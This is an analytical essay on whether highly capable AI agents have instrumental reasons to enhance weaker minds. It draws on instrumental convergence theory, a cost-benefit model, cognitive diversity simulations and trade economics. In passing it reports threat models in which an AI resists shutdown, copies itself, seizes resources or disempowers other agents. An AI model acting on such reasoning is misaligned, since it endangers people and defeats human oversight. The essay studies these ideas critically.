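# Whether highly capable agents have incentives to enhance other minds

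## What it means to have an incentive to enhance another mind

A very capable agent, such as an advanced artificial intelligence, would share the world with less capable minds. It could leave them as they are, use them, replace them, or devote resources to making them more capable. It has an incentive to enhance them if it has a reason to do so apart from any fondness for them. People who think it does have such a reason point out that different minds find different solutions and that specialists produce more together than apart. Sceptics answer that a stronger mind can compete with the agent that enhanced it, escape that agent's influence, or turn out less useful than a copy of the agent would have been.

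Few authors have asked this exact question. Most of the relevant writing starts with the broader question of what we can expect a capable agent to pursue when we don't know its ultimate goals.

### Agents, goals and enhancement

An agent is anything that chooses among actions according to what it wants. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, give an exact version. They divide the world into n regions, each of which is in some state. The agent has a utility function, a rule that gives every state a number, and the total is a sum over regions:

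U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Among the courses of action its resources allow, the agent picks one whose final state has the highest total. If the term for a region is constant, the agent is indifferent to that region and acts there only to gain something it can use elsewhere.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. If another mind is in a region to which the agent is indifferent, any effort by the agent to make that mind more capable must be instrumental. This is the hard case, because an agent that cares about others for their own sake already has a motive to help them.

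An agent has an incentive to do something when doing it would serve the agent's goals better than the best alternative. This definition is demanding because many acts benefit an agent, but less than another use of the same time and money would.

Some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning they help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Money is the everyday example. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The idea matters because, as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out, someone who knew nothing about an agent's final goals could still predict some of its instrumental ones.

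Enhancement means a lasting increase in what a mind can perceive, learn, work out or communicate. The enhancer is the agent that provides the resources for it, and the recipient is the human, animal or artificial mind that gains the ability.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess robot that wants only to win as many games as possible against good players. The example helps to distinguish enhancement from related behaviour. Suppose good players are scarce. The robot could spare the existing ones by not harming them, trade with them by paying for games, or play against a second copy of its own program. It could also coach beginners until they count as good players, which is enhancement because the beginners keep what they have learned. If the robot's builders had made teaching chess one of its final goals, the coaching would not be evidence of an incentive,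 because the robot would be doing what its builders designed it to want.

Omohundro uses the robot to show how a harmless goal can lead to harmful behaviour, and he does not discuss coaching. But the goal he describes gives the robot a reason to coach other players, and a reason to stop before they start beating it. So an agent can have an incentive to enhance another mind, but only up to a point. The incentive can also depend on an unusual goal, since a robot built to prove theorems would have no use for opponents it can beat.

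People most easily confuse helping another mind with merely sparing it. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended objective will disempower other agents in all or almost all cases, while powerful agents with uncertain objectives will refrain unless the others are a probable threat to a wide range of objectives. Even if the second conjecture is true, it implies only that weaker minds keep the agency they already have. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt even that, because in their model a powerful agent has an incentive to reshape the space that humans occupy unless its utility function places intrinsic value on the state of that space.

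### Who has made the claim

The AI researcher Mark Waser came close to this idea in 2008. In the conference paper *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics*, he argued that ethics is an attractor for intelligent behaviour, meaning a condition that a system settles into once it comes near enough. In *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, published the same year, he restated the claim for all goal-driven systems and attributed human wrongdoing to limited foresight and intelligence. He later recalled reasoning that an agent with adequate foresight will see that ignoring others works only for a short while before they turn on it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares read him as adding cooperation, collaboration and trade to the list of convergent instrumental goals.

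None of that mentions making anyone more capable, but in a later paper, *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, Waser (2014) includes self-improvement among the goals he takes to be useful to nearly everyone, along with survival, efficiency and community. He proposes measuring the morality of an action by its effect on other individuals' fulfilment of those goals. By that measure, helping another mind to improve itself is moral, and if ethics is an attractor, capable agents should end up doing it. Waser does not draw this conclusion explicitly, but it follows from the two claims together.

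In *Ethics as an Attractor* (2008), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepted that ethics might be an attractor among agents of roughly equal ability. But where one group is vastly more capable, he thought it easier to argue for a different attractor, in which members of each group treat one another ethically and the stronger group exploits the weaker. Waser replied that slavery ended because it was less profitable than cooperation, not because the slaves revolted. Goertzel answered that slaves had never been less capable by nature. Goertzel's argument is stronger, because slavery was a relation between people of equal ability, so its end cannot show what a far more capable agent would find profitable.

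In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three routes from intelligence to good conduct, including direct instrumental motives, and judged the routes insufficient or unlikely to work in highly intelligent AI without deliberate design. In his 2014 reply, Waser switches from an argument about threats to one about productivity. He says that many diverse entities do better than a single immense one, so sociability will *eventually* win even in an agent that nobody can threaten. He admits that this is far from a consensus view and that a badly designed machine could behave antisocially for long enough to be a problem, so he proposes building in moral emotions that the machine cannot modify. That may be sensible engineering, but it no longer relies on incentives as the safeguard. His 2008 proposal to count the *desire* to live and work together as part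 of intelligence has a similar weakness, because it makes intelligent agents cooperative by definition.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with future technologies, argues that two separately evolved kinds of mind may both gain by combining what each has. Its *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of an online book, adds that even an AI that outdoes humans at everything might do better by trading with them. This depends on the players being able to hold one another in check. If one of them grows nearly as large as the rest of the world, the shared expectation of voluntary dealing can collapse. The chapter advises humans, as the weaker party, to strengthen their own position, perhaps with the help of AI, biotechnology and neurotechnology. A further argument would be needed to show that the stronger party has a reason to help them do so.

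The boldest version comes from an online forum. Any agent, however strong, may one day meet a stronger one. It can insure against this by treating weaker agents well, a rule it would want the stronger agent to follow too. Agents that reason this way form a kind of alliance even before they meet, with the aim of widening the options of as many agents, and as wide a variety of agents, as possible. Widening a mind's options is close to enhancing it. But the argument works only if the strong agent takes the unseen stronger one seriously and expects it to follow the rule, and readers objected on both counts. They also pointed out that some members might use more of an alliance's resources than they could ever return. In reply, the author imagined weak civilisations living on small protected islands that take up negligible resources, but this would again only spare those civilisations rather than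 enhance them.

### The standard lists

The standard lists of convergent goals do not include improving other minds, though they probably would if doing so were useful for almost any goal.

Omohundro (2008) began the tradition with a chess robot that would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. His 2013 version sorts such tendencies, which he calls drives, into self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. The system's drive to improve applies to itself, while other agents appear as threats, as owners of resources it could obtain "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder", or as copies and proxies it creates to promote its own utility function. Omohundro gives cooperation more room in the abstract of his talk *Coopetition in Biology, Economics, and Artificial Intelligence* (2009),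 which names three things that can produce it: goals that reinforce each other, the ability to avoid clashes, or compassion on at least one side. An agent may or may not be in any of these circumstances.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists five instrumental goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Cognitive enhancement again means improving the agent's own mind. But Bostrom adds that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. If that is right, improving the adviser could sometimes be the most efficient way to make better decisions. Bostrom does not draw this conclusion, and it depends heavily on the adviser being reliable.

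The lists do not claim to be complete, so little can be concluded from the omission. They were meant to collect goals that would make an unfamiliar agent predictable or dangerous. They may also cover a more able partner under another category. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define resources broadly enough to include technology as well as matter and energy, so a skilled partner could count as one. However, their model contains only one agent, so no resource in it has goals of its own or can turn against its owner. The possibility that another mind could do so is a large part of the problem with enhancing it.

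### Useful goals and pursued goals

Even if more capable partners would help with most goals, capable agents would not necessarily try to create them. The philosopher David Thorstad makes the general point about power in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), where he separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

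Thorstad directs this point at the argument that AI systems will seize power, but it applies equally to the argument that they will enhance other minds. An agent might recognize that a more capable partner would be useful but decline to enhance one because that would conflict with another of its goals. Conversely, an agent that cares about another mind might enhance it even if doing so left the agent worse off. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) supports the premise behind both cases, arguing that evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function and that truly intelligent artificial agents would have to be similarly flexible.

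Thorstad adds that the degree to which an agent pursues something matters. Most people want some money, but very few seek control of the world. Likewise, teaching an assistant one new skill falls far short of raising it to an equal, so evidence that an agent would do the first is only weak evidence that it would do the second.

### A simple account of the incentive

The account below keeps the considerations apart. It is not taken from any of these works, although Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, made a similar comparison when he tied the likelihood of AI aggression to what the AI could expect from cooperating instead.

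Let the enhancer pay a cost c. The enhancement raises the joint output of enhancer and recipient by D, and the enhancer keeps a share s of the increase. It also raises by q the probability that the enhancer loses some stake L, such as its resources or its position. Measure c, D and L in units of whatever the enhancer values. Its expected net return is then

sD − qL − c

The agent has an incentive only if the net return on enhancing the other mind is positive and exceeds A, the net return on the best alternative use of the same resources.

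If c = 10, D = 100, s = 0.3, q = 0.01 and L = 1,000, the enhancer's share of the gain is 30, the expected loss is 10 and the cost is 10, so the net return is 10. If q rises by two percentage points to 0.03, the expected loss becomes 30 and the net return falls to −10. The enhancer then has no incentive to proceed, although joint output still rises by 100. The break-even value of q is 0.02.

If q is 0.01 again, but the agent could earn A = 15 by doing something else, such as running another copy of itself, it prefers the alternative. Enhancement is still better for it than doing nothing. The agent would choose enhancement over the alternative only if its share of the gain rose above 0.35 or the added risk fell below 0.005.

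The numbers are invented and the terms are not independent. A lesson that makes a pupil more productive may also make it more dangerous, as it would in the chess robot's case. Still, the account shows where the disagreements lie. Waser's later argument and the Foresight Institute's are mostly about D. Goertzel's objection is about A, since a much stronger agent could instead exploit the weaker party. The share s relates to what the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest, a ruler's stake in the productivity of the subjects whose output it taxes. The term q relates to the commitment problem, in which a party that will grow stronger cannot bind itself now not to use that strength later. The rest of the discussion examines D, A, s and q in turn.

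## How different ways of thinking add to what a group can solve

D, the amount by which enhancement raises joint output, need not be close to zero when the enhancer is far more capable than the recipient, because a mind that does worse on average can sometimes succeed where a better one fails. The usual explanation is cognitive diversity, meaning differences between minds in how they represent problems and search for solutions.

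### Searching around a ring

The best-known model of this effect is in Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). It describes a problem solver by its perspective, which is how it internally encodes possible solutions, and its heuristic, which is how it chooses what to consider next. A solution is a local optimum for a problem solver if nothing it would go on to consider is better. The search stops there, even if a much better solution exists elsewhere.

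In their main simulation, the possible solutions are 2,000 points on a ring, each with a random value between 0 and 100. All agents share the same perspective but differ in their heuristics, each of which is an ordered list of three different step sizes from 1 to 12. This gives 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents. An agent checks the point that is its first step size ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then tries its second step size, its third, and its first again, stopping when none of the three leads to a higher value. An agent's ability is the average value of the points where it stops, over all 2,000 starting points.

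The agents in a group take turns. The first improves the solution until it can't find a better one, then the next starts from that solution and does the same. They keep going around the group until no member can improve the solution. Hong and Page compared a group of the individually best agents with a group of randomly chosen agents, averaging the results over 50 trials.

| Group | Best agents | Random agents |
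|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 agents, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 agents, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random groups won each time. Hong and Page attribute this to the best agents' tendency to use the same few step sizes, so that they get stuck at the same points. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, with groups of nine on 1,000 rings. The best agents averaged 92.53 and the random ones 94.82, and the random group won on 97.6 percent of the rings.

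However, these agents are all about equally able. In a typical run that Hong and Page report, the best of the 1,320 agents scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. So the simulation shows that it can be worth giving up a little ability for a lot of variety. It doesn't include an agent far more able than the rest, and that is the case that matters for a very capable enhancer.

### How a weaker agent rescues a stronger one

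In an example small enough to work through by hand, points 1 to 6 on a ring have the values 10, 40, 70, 30, 90 and 20. Each agent has a single step size and is named after it, so agent 1 looks one point ahead, agent 2 looks two and agent 3 looks three. Agent 1 is the enhancer and always goes first in the relays. The table gives the value that each agent or pair finally reaches.

| Start (value) | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | 1 with 2 | 1 with 3 |
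|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (10) | 70 | 90 | 30 | 90 | 70 |
| 2 (40) | 70 | 40 | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| 3 (70) | 70 | 90 | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| 4 (30) | 90 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 (90) | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 6 (20) | 20 | 40 | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| Average | 68.3 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 90.0 | 76.7 |

In the search that begins at point 6, worth 20, agent 1 is stuck immediately because the next point around the ring is worth only 10. Agent 2 jumps to point 2, worth 40, and then gets stuck too. From there, agent 1 can move to point 3, worth 70, and agent 2 can then move to point 5, worth 90. Alone, agent 1 would have ended at 20 and agent 2 at 40.

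Agents 2 and 3 are equally able, and both are weaker than agent 1. Yet agent 2 adds 21.7 to the score agent 1 achieves alone, and agent 3 adds only 8.3. A copy of agent 1 adds nothing, even though it is more able than either. Agent 1 stops at points 3, 5 and 6. Agent 2 adds more than agent 3 because it can improve on point 3, where agent 1 ends up from half of the starting points. Both can improve on point 6, and neither can improve on point 5.

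In symbols, let V(x) be the value of a point x and let φ(x) be the point where the recipient stops if it starts from x. When the enhancer searches first, the recipient adds nothing unless

V(φ(s)) > V(s)

for at least one point s at which the enhancer stops. How much it adds depends on how often the enhancer stops at such points and how large the improvement is. The recipient's average score appears nowhere in the condition. Hong and Page make the same point about people when they write that how differently someone thinks may predict their contribution better than how well they would do alone.

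Working from the enhancer's answers can lead to a worse result. From point 2, agent 3 would have reached 90 alone, but agent 1 moves the search to point 3, which agent 3 cannot leave. If the two had searched separately and kept the better answer, their average would have been 80 instead of 76.7.

The condition becomes harder to meet as the enhancer improves. On a large ring of random values, an agent with m step sizes stops at a point that is higher than the m others it checks, and so is the highest of m + 1 random draws. Counting all such points equally, their average value is 100(m + 1)/(m + 2), and a new step size finds a higher point with probability 1/(m + 2). With three step sizes, the average is 80 and a new one helps at one stopping point in five. With twelve, the average is about 93 and a new one helps at one in fourteen. With a hundred, a new one helps at about one in a hundred.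 In this model, a more capable enhancer therefore gets less from each additional way of thinking, though adding one might still be worthwhile if the problem were important enough.

### What the theorem proves

Hong and Page also offer a theorem to explain the simulation. There is a finite set of solutions X with a single best one, x\*. An agent is a rule φ that takes every starting point to a stopping point of at least equal value, and leaves that stopping point where it is if applied again. They then assume:

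- Difficulty: every agent fails to reach x\* from at least one starting point.
- Diversity: for every solution other than x\*, some agent moves away from it.
- Uniqueness: one agent has a higher average score than all the others.

Agents are drawn at random from this set, with replacement, so the same agent can come up many times. Under the theorem, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N larger than N₁, such that N₁ agents drawn at random do better together than the N₁ best of N agents drawn at random.

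In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson explains the proof with a die. Suppose there are six agents, one for each face, and agent 1 is the best. The first group is chosen by 50 rolls and will almost certainly include all six agents (the chance that any is missing is below 0.07 percent). The second group is the best 50 agents from 10,000 rolls, which will almost certainly be 50 copies of agent 1. For every point except the best, someone in the first group can improve on it, so that group always reaches the best point, x\*. The copies all get stuck in the same places, so they do no better than agent 1 alone, which by assumption sometimes fails.

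Thompson concludes that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. She adds that it does not apply to hiring, since an employer cannot choose among thousands of clones of six applicants. This objection is weaker for an artificial enhancer, which might face a choice between copies of itself and different minds. But her other objection, that the model makes any number of copies no better than one, then matters more. Real copies could divide up the work, and the theorem's result in favor of different minds depends on assuming that copies do not.

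She also found an error in the theorem. If two solutions have the same value, an agent can move from one to the other without improving anything, which satisfies the diversity assumption but does not help the group. Her counterexample has four solutions worth 1, 2, 2 and 3, and three agents who together do no better than the best of them alone. The theorem holds if we also assume that no two solutions have equal value. Grim and colleagues consider this a minor correction, and say that Page had already added a sufficient assumption in a 2007 book.

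The theorem does not explain the simulation's results either. Thompson points out that if the best point on the ring is not within reach of the second-best, every agent gets stuck at the second-best. With 2,000 points and steps of up to 20, the chance that the best point is within reach is 20 in 1,999, or about 1 percent, so the theorem's diversity assumption fails in almost every run.

### Was it diversity or randomness?

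Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but gave a different explanation. She argues that randomness often improves algorithms, and that the random group won because it was random. If diversity had been the cause, a group chosen for maximum diversity should have done even better. She built such groups using Hong and Page's measure of diversity, and all of them did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

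That is a poor measure, though, because it compares two agents' step sizes position by position. An agent with steps (5, 6, 9) and another with steps (9, 5, 6) count as completely different, even though both check the same three distances and get stuck at the same points. When one is stuck, the other can't find an improvement either.

Grim and colleagues looked instead at coverage, the number of different step sizes among a group's members. Groups they built for maximum coverage clearly outperformed the random ones. Thompson's own example fits this explanation. She lists one best group and one random group, with steps of up to 20. Their diversity scores on Hong and Page's measure are close, at 120 and 131 out of a possible 135, but the best group has only 10 of the 20 step sizes, while the random group has 19.

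Other replies disagree about how much of Thompson's criticism to keep. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls her objections to the theorem incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to its validity, but finds considerable value in her discussion of randomization. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends the original explanation and concludes that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. The coverage results favour Singer. They also mean that an enhancer could look for a recipient whose methods fill the gaps in its own, instead of having to collect minds at random.

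### When ability matters more

On a purely random ring, an agent that does well is mostly lucky. Grim and colleagues found that the best step sizes on one ring did not help predict the best ones on another. Real expertise carries over to similar problems, so they asked what happens when the ring has some structure that an agent could exploit.

To give the ring structure, they assigned random values only to scattered points and joined them with straight lines. The average distance between those points is the smoothing factor. On a smoother ring, a good solution usually has good neighbours, so an agent can make steady progress by small steps. Certain heuristics then do well on many different rings. At a smoothing factor of 3, all of the top agents had a step of one point, and 85 percent also had the longest available step, 12 points, which helped them jump across stretches of low values.

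In these conditions, groups of the best agents start to outperform groups of random agents. With steps of up to 12, this happens at a smoothing factor of 4. The margin beyond that point is small. At a factor of 6, the best agents averaged 0.760 of the maximum and the random agents 0.756.

Diverse groups regain their advantage when there are more methods to choose from. At a smoothing factor of 8, random groups win again once the available steps go up to 24. As a rough rule, they win if the longest step is at least three times the smoothing factor. How a group works together also matters. In what Grim and colleagues call a tournament, all members search at once from the same point, and the best result becomes everyone's next starting point. This favours diverse groups much more than the relay does, although Hong and Page had thought the choice made no apparent difference.

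Groups that mixed top agents with random ones often did best. According to the online supplement to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, tournament groups of nine with at least one agent of each kind beat groups made up entirely of either kind at every level of smoothness, and mixed groups with three or four top agents did better than those with more. In relays on smoother rings, groups with seven or eight top agents and one or two random ones did best.

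The supplement also contains two results that give an enhancer reason to expect less benefit from diversity. Ability matters more relative to diversity in smaller groups, and an enhancer with a single recipient would be in a group of two, smaller than any that was simulated. One top agent alone usually did far worse than any group, but in some relays on very smooth rings it beat nine random agents together. So a capable enhancer has most to gain from a different mind on irregular problems with many possible approaches, and least on problems where its own methods already work consistently.

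### Diversity among AI systems

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) apply this research to AI. They criticize AI development, benchmarking and safety research for concentrating on single models, and argue that diverse groups of AI agents are more likely to produce deep breakthroughs.

Singer and Garzino Demo expect groups whose members think differently to have several advantages. They search more of the possible solutions and are slower to settle on a wrong answer. For decades, for example, most researchers blamed stomach acid for peptic ulcers, and a mid-century study seemed to rule out bacteria, but a few dissenters kept pursuing the bacterial hypothesis until decisive evidence arrived. A diverse group can also give cautious work to some members and speculative work to others, so no member has to be both reliable and daring. Singer and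 Garzino Demo think AI agents would get these benefits with less coordination effort than people need, since differences in training cause no personal friction between models.

The simplest way to make AI agents differ is to increase randomness. A language model chooses each word, or piece of a word, from a range of probable ones, and making that choice more random causes two runs of the same model to diverge. Instructions can also give copies of a model different perspectives, so that one reasons like an economist and another like a political theorist. The deepest differences come from training data or architecture, and agents that differ in these ways tend to make different mistakes.

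Only differences in constitution give an enhancer a clear reason to improve another mind, because it can get stochasticity by running itself several times and differences of perspective by instructing its copies differently. The strength of that reason depends on how much these simpler methods can achieve. Singer and Garzino Demo say that differences of perspective can bring the benefits of diversity with a single underlying model. But they also say that telling a model to criticise its own reasoning is not enough, because its internal critics will generally share the gaps in its training. These claims seem to conflict, but both can be true if instructions help with some errors and not others. The remaining errors then give the enhancer its reason to look for a different mind.

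*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* states its case more confidently than the models it relies on justify. It presents Hong and Page as having proved that, on sufficiently difficult problems, diverse groups can be expected to outperform groups of experts. But the 2019 paper that Singer co-authored with Grim found that this result depends on the smoothness of the problem, the supply of methods and the way the group works, and it warned against reading the result broadly. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* reports no experiments of its own to determine which of these conditions AI systems meet.

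Some evidence suggests that different language models have different strengths. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions with many valid answers. Each model's score was the total quality of the distinct answers it listed, relative to the best possible list of the same length. None of the models dominated the others, which is a reason to choose different models for different questions. This does not show that two models working together would do better than one, and questions with many valid answers are unlike problems with one solution that is hard to find.

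For an enhancer, the fair comparison is between adding a different model and giving the best model more attempts. Suppose the best model faces 100 problems whose answers are easy to check. It always solves 60 of them, solves another 20 half of the time, and never solves the last 20. On average, it solves 70 with one attempt at each problem and 78.75 with four. Now suppose the enhancer gives the best model one attempt and gives the other three to a weaker model, which reliably solves some of the last 20 but none of the problems that the best model solves half of the time. If the weaker model solves five of the last 20, the average total is 75, which is worse than four attempts by the best model. If it solves nine, the total is 79, which is slightly better.

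### Shared mistakes and the need to check

On the ring, an agent can always see whether a new point is higher than the old one, but many real questions have no such test. Duijf notes in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* that researchers had not systematically studied the trade-off between diversity and expertise in small deliberating groups that sort cases into two classes. Simple arithmetic shows why the lack of a test matters for such groups.

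Suppose the enhancer gets 10 out of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong and the recipient gets 30 wrong. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 3 questions on average, so the recipient is right on 7 of the 10 that the enhancer misses. If they have similar blind spots and are both wrong on 9, the recipient can correct only one of the enhancer's errors. The number of errors the recipient can correct is the enhancer's total minus the errors they share.

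The enhancer must recognise a rescue to use it. With independent errors, the two disagree on 34 questions, and the enhancer is right on 27 of them. If it knows only the two error rates, its best policy is always to trust its own answer, so the recipient contributes nothing. If it can check the answers, it gains the 7 that the recipient got right. A weaker mind is therefore most useful in work such as mathematics or programming, where finding a good answer is much harder than confirming one. It is less useful in matters of judgement, unless its disagreement at least helps the enhancer decide which answers to reconsider.

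### Humility as a reason to listen

An agent's attitude towards its own errors affects whether it looks for them. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposes designing superintelligent AI to be humble, cautious and multilateral. His example of humility is a professor who knows far more about Kant than any undergraduate and could win any argument with them, but still accepts that a student may be right about a point of interpretation. A cautious agent would test its plans in small steps, and a multilateral one would seek support from people and from other AI systems with different designs or goals before acting.

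Schwitzgebel proposes a design for reducing the risk of catastrophe and doesn't predict what capable agents will want, but some of his reasoning is relevant to their interests. He argues that when several superintelligent systems react to one another at full capacity, none of them can foresee all the important consequences of intervening. An agent in that position has a reason to consult others. If it wants their approval to be informed, and rejects manipulation as Schwitzgebel asks, it also has some reason to help them understand what they are approving.

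An agent with good reason to listen to other minds may still have little reason to enhance them. Schwitzgebel suggests that a superintelligence could stay humble by imagining another superintelligence that disagrees with it, which would require no help from weaker minds. He also considers an agent inspired by Daoism that would value humans much as a nature lover values wild animals, and would leave them alone. That agent might well refuse to enhance anyone. Jared Harris, a commenter on the essay, warned that this attitude could lead to preserving humanity like scenery or covertly steering it, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree.

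Edge's *Another Kind Of Diversity*, an essay about AIs that think like humans and AIs that do not, describes a more generous motive. AIs that think like humans might look for a purpose and find one in raising human consciousness, so that some would measure their success by ours. Improving people would be a final goal for them. The only reason the essay gives for adopting this goal is that these AIs need some purpose, and many other goals would also provide one.

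### When teaching removes the difference

Enhancing another mind may destroy the different way of thinking that made it useful. The six-point ring shows how this can happen when an agent takes the obvious approach of teaching the other mind what the agent already knows.

Suppose agent 1 persuades agent 2 to look one point ahead instead of two. Agent 2's individual score rises from 63.3 to 68.3, but the pair's score falls from 90 to 68.3 because agent 2 has become a copy of agent 1. D is therefore −21.7.

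If agent 2 keeps its old method and adds the new one, it reaches 90 on its own from every starting point. The pair loses nothing, but it was already reaching 90, so D is zero. Agent 1 has used resources to teach agent 2 and is no better off, and agent 2 no longer needs it.

Now suppose agent 1 pays for agent 3 to work out how to look two points ahead, in addition to its old step of three. The pair's score rises from 76.7 to 90, and D is 13.3. This time agent 3 learned something agent 1 could not do.

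Shared errors produce the same pattern. The recipient in the example was wrong on 30 questions, 3 of which the enhancer also missed. After training on the enhancer's answers, it might be wrong on only 10, but share 8 of those errors with the enhancer. Its error rate would fall by two-thirds, but the number of possible rescues, meaning questions that the enhancer misses and the recipient gets right, would fall from 7 to 2. If the recipient had reached the same accuracy independently, the two would have shared one error, and the possible rescues would have risen to 9. The enhancer therefore has to count the errors they still share, because the recipient's accuracy alone doesn't show whether the training was worthwhile.

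Despite these examples, some teaching can still help a group. On the smoother rings, some methods worked almost everywhere, and groups made up mostly of top agents did very well. An agent that lacks a basic method may need to learn it before its unusual ideas are useful. In the simulations by Grim and colleagues, the loss came from making everyone alike, and one or two different members out of nine were often enough to avoid it.

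An enhancer could also try to protect a recipient's different way of thinking. *Another Kind Of Diversity* recommends putting some AIs in unfamiliar places, such as the Moon or the bottom of an ocean trench, and letting them educate themselves without human guidance. Singer and Garzino Demo would keep some groups of AI agents apart, so that a cautious manager could not suppress a strange idea before anyone had developed it. Under both proposals, the enhancer would provide resources and then give up some of its influence over how the recipient thinks.

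Minds developed in isolation may represent a problem so differently that they can't understand each other's solutions. Hong and Page suggest that firms might want people with similar perspectives and different heuristics, who can communicate easily but search for solutions in different ways. For an enhancer, that would mean teaching the recipient a common language for describing problems and letting it find its own ways of solving them.

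## How specialisation and trade make a more able partner worth having

Two minds that solve problems in exactly the same way can still produce more together than apart if they divide the work. The second mind contributes by doing part of the job while the first does the rest, even if it never has an idea that the first would have missed. So D, the rise in joint output, can be positive even when enhancement adds nothing to cognitive diversity.

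### Dividing the work

Someone who does one task all day gets better at it through practice and loses no time switching tasks, while other people do the rest of the work. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, add that learning a skill is more worthwhile the more often a person will use it. A doctor who operates every day has more reason to study surgery than one who operates twice a year.

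The two economists built a model around this idea. Making a product requires a continuous range of tasks, none of which can go undone. A team of n equally able workers divides the range equally, and each member splits their time between learning their tasks and doing them. In a larger team, each member has a narrower range to learn, so B, the output per member before coordination costs, rises with n. B also rises with H, the members' general knowledge, which helps them to learn particular skills. But C, the coordination cost per member, rises with n too. Net output per member is

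y = B(H, n) − C(n)

and the best team size is the one at which

Bₙ = Cₙ

where the subscript means the increase that comes from making the team slightly larger. Below that size, another member would raise output per head by more than the cost of coordination. Above it, the cost rises faster.

Some coordination costs come from conflict. Members who get a small share of the output have less reason to work hard, and a member whose task is essential can hold out for more. Other costs come from error, since each added specialist is another person who might pass on misleading information. Adam Smith thought that the size of the market was the main limit on specialisation, but Becker and Murphy think coordination costs usually stop it sooner. Otherwise, they argue, the several pin factories in Smith's England would have had reason to merge and divide the work more finely.

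Becker and Murphy later use the formulas B = Gn^θ for output per member and C = λn^β for coordination costs per member, where n is the size of the team, G grows with knowledge and technology, λ measures how costly coordination is, and β is larger than θ. Take θ = 0.5, β = 1, G = 10 and λ = 1. The best team then has 25 members and a net output of 25 per member, compared with 9 for someone working alone. If G rises by 20 percent, the best team grows to 36 members and net output per member rises by 44 percent, to 36. The extra knowledge makes each member more productive and also makes further specialisation worthwhile. Medicine seems to fit the pattern. Becker and Murphy report that probably no more than 15 percent of nineteenth-century physicians were specialists, compared with more than 75 percent of American physicians when they were writing.

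With the same numbers, halving λ doubles net output per member to 50. Raising knowledge, G, by about 41 percent while leaving λ unchanged would have the same effect. So an enhancer could gain as much from making its partners easier to work with as from making them more skilled.

However, all the workers in the model start out identical and become different by specialising, and a team of copies of one agent could do the same. The division of labour alone therefore gives an agent a reason to want partners, but not a reason to prefer other minds to copies of itself.

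In Becker and Murphy's model, students acquire knowledge in proportion to what their teachers know, and an efficient economy has teachers who know more than the workers producing consumer goods. This suggests that a very capable agent might do more good by teaching than by producing. But the model assumes that a person's knowledge lasts for only one period, so each generation has to teach the next. That assumption is reasonable for people, who die, but much less so for an artificial mind that can store and copy what it knows.

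### Trading with a less able partner

Unlike copies of an agent, other minds usually start with different abilities from the agent's. Because of this difference, the agent can gain from trading with another mind even if that mind is worse at everything.

Suppose agent A can make 10 designs or 10 parts in an hour, and agent B can make 1 design or 5 parts. A is better at both. But A gives up one design for each part it makes, while B gives up only a fifth of a design. B therefore has a comparative advantage in parts, and both agents gain from trade at any price between 0.2 and 1 design per part.

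Suppose the price of a part is half a design and A needs 5 parts an hour. On its own, A would spend half its time on parts and end up with 5 designs and 5 parts. If it trades, it makes 10 designs and gives B 2.5 of them for the parts. It then has 7.5 designs and 5 parts, a gain of 2.5 designs. B gets 2.5 designs, whereas it could have made only 1 by itself.

The gain is worth 15 minutes of A's time. If A needs longer than that to explain what it wants and check the parts, it should make them itself.

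Now suppose A becomes 100 times faster at both jobs. It still gives up one design for each part it makes, so the range of possible prices is the same, and an hour of B's work still gains A 2.5 designs. But A can now make 2.5 designs in 9 seconds. Comparative advantage survives any gap in ability, but as the gap widens, the gain becomes so small to the stronger agent that even a little time or effort spent on coordination cancels it. For an hour of B's work to be worth 15 minutes of A's time again, B would have to become 100 times faster at making parts, and A would need a use for 500 parts an hour. An agent that is growing more capable therefore has a reason to make its trading partners more capable too, if it has no better source of what they supply.

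This comparison is only between trading and not trading. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected that a much stronger agent could take its partner's resources instead.

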